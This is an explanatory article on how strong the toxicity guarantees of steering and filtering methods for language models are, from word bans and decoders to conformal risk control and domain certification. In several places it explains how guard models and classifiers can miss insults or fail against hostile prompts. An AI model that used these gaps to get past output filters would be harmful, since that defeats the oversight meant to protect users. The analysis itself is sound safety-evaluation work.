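The strictest guarantee about a steered model's output is a *hard rule*, for example that a listed word never appears. A *statistical bound* is weaker. With a stated level of confidence, it limits the share of outputs that a particular judge rates as toxic for a particular population of prompts. An *average improvement* is weaker still and means only that the steered model's output was less toxic on average in a test.

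On their own, instructions, example sentences, soft prompts, activation steering and decoders such as ALICE, GeDi and SASA improve the output only on average. Testing a system with one of these methods in place on enough prompts can give a statistical bound, but that bound comes from the test rather than the method.

### Why weighted scores forbid nothing

Many of these decoders multiply a token's probability by a score between 0 and 1, raised to some power ω. If the probability and the score are both above zero, so is the product. Suppose a toxic token has a probability of 0.20 and a harmlessness score of 0.05, while the only alternative has a probability of 0.80 and a score of 0.95. With ω = 3, the toxic token's probability falls from 20% to 0.0036%, so it would still turn up about 36 times in a million such choices.

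Stronger steering doesn't help when the classifier is wrong. If the toxic token starts a polite insult and scores 0.95 like the other tokens, the scores cancel out and its probability stays at 20%, whatever the value of ω.

Beam search, which ALICE uses, discards low-scoring candidates completely. But it ranks candidates against each other, so it can still output a toxic sentence if the alternatives score even worse. A soft prompt changes only the numbers that go into the softmax, which never gives a token a probability of exactly zero.

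### Banning words does not ban meanings

A word ban can guarantee that the banned words never appear. But the usual kind blocks each banned token only when it comes up, and by then the sentence may already be leading to an insult. Suppose a model is equally likely to begin a sentence in two ways, and the next word is a banned one 90% of the time after the first beginning and 10% of the time after the second. Under the usual ban, the model still uses the first beginning half the time, and another word replaces the banned one whenever it would have come next. If the model instead sampled from complete sentences that obey the ban, in proportion to their original probabilities, it would use the first beginning only 10% of the time. The first beginning leads to an allowed sentence with probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and the second with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, so the first accounts for 0.05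 / (0.05 + 0.45) = 10% of allowed sentences.

An exact calculation of this kind is far too slow for a real language model. Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2024), in *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling*, approximate it with a method called Gen-C:

1. The model writes a draft without restrictions.
2. For each position in the draft, the program calculates how likely every possible token would be there if the rest of the draft stayed the same. This gives a simple probability distribution over texts similar to the draft.
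3. The program converts the rule into a network of AND and OR gates. It uses the network to draw a new text from the simple distribution, considering only texts that obey the rule.
4. It does this for several drafts and picks one of the new texts at random, with weights that correct for the difference between the simple distribution and the model's own.

The output obeys the rule because every text in the final draw does. The approximation affects only how closely the choice among permitted texts matches the model's own probabilities. Gen-C also checks for the different ways a banned word can be split into tokens, which a careless ban could miss.

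Ahmed and colleagues banned a list of slurs, swear words and other profanity from the output of Llama 3 8B and measured toxicity probability on RealToxicityPrompts:

| Method | All prompts | Toxic prompts | Harmless prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 14.26% | 38.30% | 7.60% | 14.45 |
| Usual word ban | 12.47% | 32.43% | 6.93% | 14.50 |
| Gen-C | 11.04% | 28.00% | 6.35% | 14.50 |

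Gen-C reduced toxicity more than the usual ban with no further loss of fluency, as one would expect if it avoids sentences that are heading toward a banned word. Even so, more than three quarters of the original toxicity probability remained. The rule says nothing about insults in ordinary words, or about a slur with one letter changed. (Ahmed and colleagues give the number of continuations per prompt as 5 in one place and 25 in another, so these rates are hard to compare with other results.)

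Other methods can also guarantee words but not meanings. To guarantee required keywords, Yidou-Weng and colleagues combined their look-ahead model with an *automaton*, a small program that reads text token by token and accepts only text that obeys a rule. No such program exists for toxicity, so they could only change how likely toxic text was. The look-ahead calculation in *TRACE Back from the Future* is exact for the hidden Markov model but only approximate for the language model it imitates, and the calculation relies on a simple classifier to recognise toxicity.

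A developer can guarantee a limit on the toxicity score that a classifier gives to any text shown to users. A program could score each finished text before showing it and withhold any that scores 0.5 or more. Users could still see toxic texts that the classifier misses.

### What a test can establish

A model with a low toxicity probability can still produce a fairly high number of toxic texts. DetoxiGen's 0.115 over 25 continuations implies an average rate of at least $1-0.885^{1/25}$, or about 0.49% per continuation, which is 4,900 toxic texts in a million. The true rate could be much higher. It would be 11.5%, with the same toxicity probability, if 11.5% of the prompts always produced toxic text and the rest never did.

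Even a much lower rate leads to failures when a model is used often. If 0.1% of outputs are toxic, the chance of at least one toxic text in 1,000 independent outputs is

$$1-0.999^{1000}\approx0.63$$

Suppose a developer tests 3,000 independent outputs and finds no toxic ones. If the true rate of toxic outputs were *q*, the chance of this result would be $(1-q)^{3000}$, which falls below 5% once *q* exceeds about 0.1%. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 0.1%, which still allows about 1,000 toxic texts in a million. Ruling out a rate of one in a million with the same confidence would take about 3 million tests without a failure.

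The bound applies only to prompts drawn from the same population as the test prompts. The tests must also be independent, so 25 continuations for each of 120 prompts don't count as 3,000 tests. If one prompt in a hundred reliably produces insults, a sample of 120 prompts has a 30% chance of including none of them.

The strongest average improvements have the same limitation. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) reports that a method called SConE cut toxicity probability from 37.25% to 0.25%, compared with 2.75% for choosing the best of several finished texts. The published percentages are consistent with a test of 200 toxic and 200 harmless prompts, in which case 0.25% would mean one failure in 400. At 95% confidence, the true rate could then be as high as about 1.2%.

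*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out that tests typically use hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. It proposes extrapolating from small tests to larger numbers of queries. Most of the danger often comes from the few riskiest queries, and the risk of the worst one tends to grow in a regular pattern as the number of queries increases. In 86% of the tests on misuse, forecasts for 90,000 queries based on 900 came within a factor of ten of the true risk. Such forecasts can warn of failures that a small test would miss, but they don't guarantee anything, because they depend on the pattern continuing.

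For a single prompt, *BEAVER* (2025) calculates bounds on the probability that a model's answer obeys a rule, without sampling. Its verifier builds a tree of possible answers and reads the probability of each branch from the model. Suppose complete answers that obey the rule have a total probability of 0.70, complete answers that break it have 0.02, and the remaining 0.28 is unexplored. The model then obeys the rule with a probability between 0.70 and 0.98. Each step can only narrow this range, and the true value is always inside it. But the number of branches grows enormously with the length of the text, and the result covers only that prompt. The method also needs a checker to decide whether a complete answer obeys the rule, which for toxicity would again be a classifier.

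### GenCtrl: which outputs can a user reach?

Before relying on a steering method, a developer might want to know whether it can produce the intended results. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) treat a conversation with a model as a system that the user controls through prompts, and they measure one property of the output, such as its length or formality. The *reachable set* contains every value of that property that the user can obtain from a given start to the conversation, and the *controllable set* contains those obtainable from every start. Since they can't test every start, they estimate which values can be reached from a large share of them, such as 90%.

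To estimate a reachable set, they draw inputs at random, run the conversation and record the results. They divide a continuous measure such as formality into a finite number of bins. If there are *N* bins or categories, the number of samples *m* must satisfy

$$m\ge\max\!\left(N,\ \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}\right)$$

With confidence of at least 1 − δ, the samples then include every category whose probability is at least *p*. The chance of missing any given one of these categories in *m* samples is at most $(1-p)^m$, so the chance of missing at least one is at most $N(1-p)^m$. Setting this equal to δ and solving for *m* gives the second term.

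Suppose the categories are "toxic" and "harmless", δ is 0.05 and *p* is 0.01. The formula gives 367.04, so 368 samples are enough. If none of them is toxic, the developer can be 95% confident that the probability of toxic output is below 1% for inputs drawn in the same way.

The bound doesn't cover outcomes rarer than *p*. If toxic text had a probability of 0.1%, 368 samples would include none 69% of the time. Lowering *p* to one in a million would take about 3.7 million samples.

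Estimating the controllable set also requires many starts. To find the values that can be reached from at least a share 1 − α of them, the number of starts *k* must satisfy

$$k\ge\frac{\log(\varepsilon\,\delta_C)}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

where ε limits how much the estimate may wrongly include and $\delta_C$ is the permitted chance of exceeding that limit. With α = 0.1, ε = 0.1 and $\delta_C$ = 0.05, the formula gives 51 starts. The reachable set for each start can also be wrong, and these risks add up. To be about 90% confident overall with two categories and *p* = 0.01, a developer would need 757 samples per start, or 38,607 conversations.

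Cheng and colleagues named toxicity as a possible category but didn't test it. In their main experiment, they asked three small models to write text with a given level of formality between 0 and 1. A separate model measured the formality of each answer, and after each failure the program reported it to the tested model. Without examples, none of the three models could reach the whole range within five turns. With five example sentences in the first request, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B could reach the whole range from at least 90% of the starting points, but SmolLM3 3B could not.

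The feedback often made the models overshoot. When asked for 96.31% formality in one conversation, Qwen3 produced text at 99.72% and stayed above 99.6% in the later attempts whose scores Cheng and colleagues report. It usually copied the example closest to the target and changed a few words. This worked well for targets near an example, such as 25.65%, for which its second attempt scored 25.24%.

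Results on one task didn't predict results on another. When the target was an average word length between 2 and 10 letters, Gemma 3 could reach 61% of the range, SmolLM3 18% and Qwen3 7%. Qwen3 was fully controllable on a task that asked for an even or an odd number. SmolLM3 usually gave the right kind of number but failed the test for controllability, because a model can have a high average and be unable to reach a value from some starting points. Larger models did better overall, but even a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model given no examples missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random guessing.

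Cheng and colleagues conclude that controllability is fragile and that developers should test it instead of assuming it. Their guarantees hold only for the chosen measure and the chosen method of sampling inputs and starting points, so a developer who changes either has to repeat the test. If a classifier measures toxicity, its errors affect the result.

A fully controllable model would produce toxic text on request, but a company concerned with safety usually wants no input to produce it. Tests on random inputs are weak evidence of that, since a hostile user would search for inputs that work.

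### Conformal risk control: a bound on human ratings

*Conformal* methods use a sample of labelled cases to set a threshold that keeps future errors below a target. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, apply this idea to toxicity. Their method limits toxicity as people rate it, even though a classifier does the filtering:

1. The developer draws prompts from the population that the system will serve, has the model write several responses to each, and asks people to rate how toxic they are.
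2. For each possible threshold λ, the program keeps the responses with a classifier score below λ and notes the worst human rating among them for each prompt.
3. It averages these worst ratings over the most toxic tail, for example the top 10% of prompts, and adds a margin for sampling error.
4. It chooses the highest λ for which this total stays below the target α, provided that every lower λ also meets the target.

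In use, the system draws responses until one scores below λ. It can also decline to answer, which counts as a toxicity of zero.

The guarantee holds no matter how poorly the classifier matches human judgments. If the classifier is poor, the method sets a stricter threshold and discards more responses. If only one response in 20 to a prompt passes, the system needs 20 attempts on average to produce one that passes.

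Chen and colleagues assume that future prompts come from the same population as the rated ones, and that the human ratings are correct. The guarantee for their main version holds only in the limit of a very large number of prompts. Two other, more cautious versions have guarantees for samples of any size, but they discard more responses.

The experiment tested all three versions with Llama 2 7B on 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The classifier Detoxify stood in for human raters, and a version of Detoxify retrained on a biased sample filtered the responses. All three versions kept average toxicity in the tail below the targets, which ranged from 0.15 to 0.35. Filtering took less computation when the two classifiers agreed more closely. The results support the mathematics but don't show how the method works with real raters, who may disagree or change their standards.

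A limit on the average toxicity of the most toxic responses also allows some very toxic text. If the worst 10% of responses may average 0.25, up to 5% of all responses could score 0.5.

A system that can only show or withhold a response, without drawing another, faces a minimum refusal rate. Suppose a share μ of its responses is toxic, and the developer wants at most a share α of the responses it shows to be toxic. If it shows a share *s*, these contribute at most α*s* to the total, and the withheld responses can contribute at most 1 − *s*. Therefore

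$$\mu\le\alpha s+(1-s),\qquad\text{so}\qquad 1-s\ge\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

To reduce the rate of toxic responses from 20% to 5%, a system must withhold at least 15.8% of its responses, even with a perfect classifier. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) uses this calculation to check whether a target is realistic before a developer tries to meet it.

Kotte also tested what happens when the population changes, using tasks that involved extracting information, answering questions and classifying text, not avoiding toxicity. With a threshold set on one dataset and test questions from another, the system missed its target in 14 of 16 cases. Continually adjusting the threshold didn't prevent these failures. A threshold set on ordinary customers' prompts may likewise fail once hostile users arrive.

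### Guarantees about a score

Several other methods provably limit the score an automatic judge gives the text, but they don't guarantee that the judge is right. In *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) use a learned cost model that assigns a cost to unsafe text as the language model writes. A response counts as safe if its total cost stays within a budget *d*, and the program tracks how much of the budget is left. With a budget of 10, a response that has used 7 would exceed the budget if its continuation added 5.

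The proof assigns an infinite penalty to any response that exceeds the budget. If a strategy for choosing tokens has a finite expected penalty, its probability of exceeding the budget is zero, because any greater probability would make the expected penalty infinite. The best strategy is therefore safe *almost surely*, meaning with probability 1, provided that a strategy with a finite expected penalty exists and the program finds it.

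Their practical system, InferenceGuard, only approximates the ideal strategy, which would never exceed the budget. It replaces the infinite penalty with a large number, estimates future costs with a small trained network, and searches among a limited number of continuations. On a standard set of harmful and harmless requests, 91.04% of responses from Alpaca 7B, which had no safety training, stayed within the budget, compared with 100% from Beaver 7B, which already had safety training. Ji and colleagues used the same cost model to guide the search and to score the results, and they leave open whether their guarantee still holds against prompts designed to get around safety measures.

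*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, October 2026) proposes checking the text with a guard model after each claim, which is roughly a sentence. If the guard model rejects the text, the program goes back and generates the claim again. The paper proves that the basic form of this procedure gives the same distribution of texts as generating complete responses and discarding those the guard model rejects. The proof assumes that a response with an unsafe beginning is always unsafe as a whole. This is doubtful for toxicity, since a text can state a prejudice in one sentence and reject it in the next.

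They also provide a formula that bounds the remaining risk, based on a test of the finished system. With 3,000 test prompts, no observed risk and 95% confidence, the bound is about 0.1%, the same as in the simple calculation above. But they define risk as the guard model's estimate that a response is unsafe, so the bound limits only that estimate, and an insult that the guard model rates as safe adds nothing to the risk.

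Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) come closest to proving a guarantee for something like a soft prompt in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*. They adjust the first token's embedding so that a toxicity score calculated from the last token stays below a threshold by a fixed margin. Unlike a soft prompt, this adjustment changes continuously as the text passes through the model's layers.

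The proof requires a classifier whose score has no abrupt jumps, but a developer can use a smooth approximation of a real classifier. If the threshold is 0.50, the margin is 0.10 and the approximation is always within 0.04 of the real classifier's score, the real score stays at or below 0.44. The proof also requires the score to start on the safe side of the margin and the first token to have enough influence on the last one throughout. It treats the layers as a continuous process and ignores the random choice of tokens. Singh and colleagues state that their guarantees apply to the score in this idealised model, not to the behaviour of a deployed language model.

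### A bound that holds for every prompt

Statistical bounds fail when a hostile user chooses prompts unlike those in the test. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, avoid this problem with a second, smaller model that never sees the prompt. They train this guide model only on permitted subjects, such as medical questions. The main model *L* proposes a response *y* to the prompt *x*, and the program accepts it only if

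$$L(y\mid x)\le 2^{kn}\,G(y)$$

where *G* is the guide model's probability for the response, *n* is its length in tokens and *k* sets how strict the check is. If the program rejects a response, it can try again, up to *T* times in total. The final system *M* then satisfies

$$M(y\mid x)\le T\,2^{kn}\,G(y)\qquad\text{for every prompt }x$$

The bound holds because the system can produce *y* in any single attempt only if *L* gives it a probability below the limit, and *T* attempts multiply the chance by at most *T*. The right-hand side doesn't contain *x*, so no prompt can raise it.

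In tests on Shakespeare, computer news and medical questions, 95% of the off-topic texts had a bound below one in 10 billion. Stricter bounds lowered the certified score on a medical benchmark. The main model answered 73.4% of the questions correctly, but the certified score was 66.7% when every off-topic text in the test set had to meet a bound of one in 100,000, and 47.7% when the bound was one in 10 billion.

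However, the bound applies to each text separately. Suppose the guide model gives each token of a 20-token insult a probability of 0.001. With *k* = 5 and one attempt, the chance of that exact insult is at most about $10^{-30}$. But an insult can take an enormous number of forms, and if the sum of their bounds exceeds 1, as it may, it places no limit on the chance of getting *some* insult. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that this sum is impractical to calculate.

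The guide model is also better at recognising a text's topic than its attitude. Emde and colleagues expect that it often can't distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. It could keep a medical chatbot from discussing tax fraud, but it might miss a demeaning sentence about disabled patients that uses much the same words as a respectful one.
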